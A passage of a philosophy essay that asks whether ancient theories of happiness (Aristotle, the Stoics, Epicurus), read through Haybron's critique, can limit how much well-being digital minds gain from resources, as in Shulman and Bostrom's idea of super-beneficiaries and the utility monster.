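Such suffering could bring back a version of the utility monster, because a being in terrible pain might absorb all the available resources, which an already happy being cannot do. Suppose a digital mind has 100,000 units of pain, and each unit of resources would remove 10 of them but at most 1 unit of pain from any human. Someone trying to reduce total pain would then give this mind all 10,000 units of resources in the earlier example, and only then would it reach the limit.

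Gloor's theory has the same feature, because he ranks experiences from perfect down through increasingly severe cravings. The Stoics denied that misery has degrees, so they could not call this mind unhappier than an ordinary fool. But they thought people should normally avoid pain, and this mind has far more of it than anyone else. The best protection is not to build such minds, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives.

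### An aim for living or a measure of need

Haybron's *Well-Being and Virtue* (2007) gives a reason to doubt that ancient conceptions of happiness can settle any question about resources. He argues that we use the idea of well-being to decide who needs help, who has given up the most, and who has more than they need. Ancient ethics, as Annas describes it, starts from the question of how I ought to live. "Virtuously" may be an excellent answer to that question without showing who needs help most.

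He thinks Aristotelian theories go wrong when people use them as accounts of both the good life and well-being. A good person wants to relieve a sick child's pain because of how it feels to the child, not merely because the illness interferes with excellent activity. He suggests it may be better to keep the ancient theories as accounts of the good life and add a separate account of well-being.

If he is right, a limit on the aim of living well need not limit the measure of well-being. A teacher may aim to get every pupil reading and fully succeed. But if the school has only one pair of glasses to give away, the teacher still needs to know which pupil sees worst. Similarly, a digital mind might have fully achieved the aim of living well and still gain more well-being than a human from the next unit of resources.

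This objection is a serious problem for anyone who uses Aristotle or the Stoics to argue against super-beneficiaries. It also affects Shulman and Bostrom, who count Aristotelian flourishing among the things digital minds might produce efficiently. If flourishing is not a measure of well-being, they cannot use it to show that super-beneficiaries are possible.

Epicurus has a better reply, because his happiness consists in freedom from pain and fear, which are among the first things we consider when we ask who needs help. In asking who has more than they need, Haybron also assumes that people can have enough, and Epicurus says when they do. A critic can still argue that Epicurus puts the limit in the wrong place, but not that his account of happiness is irrelevant to need.

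The Stoics are in a weaker position because, as Haybron points out, they would still have to say which indifferents are preferred, how strongly and why, which may require a conventional theory of well-being. Such a theory could reopen most of the paths to super-beneficiaries that the Stoics had blocked. A Stoic could then still believe that Zeus and Dion are equally happy, but use Bentham's calculations to decide how much electricity each should get.
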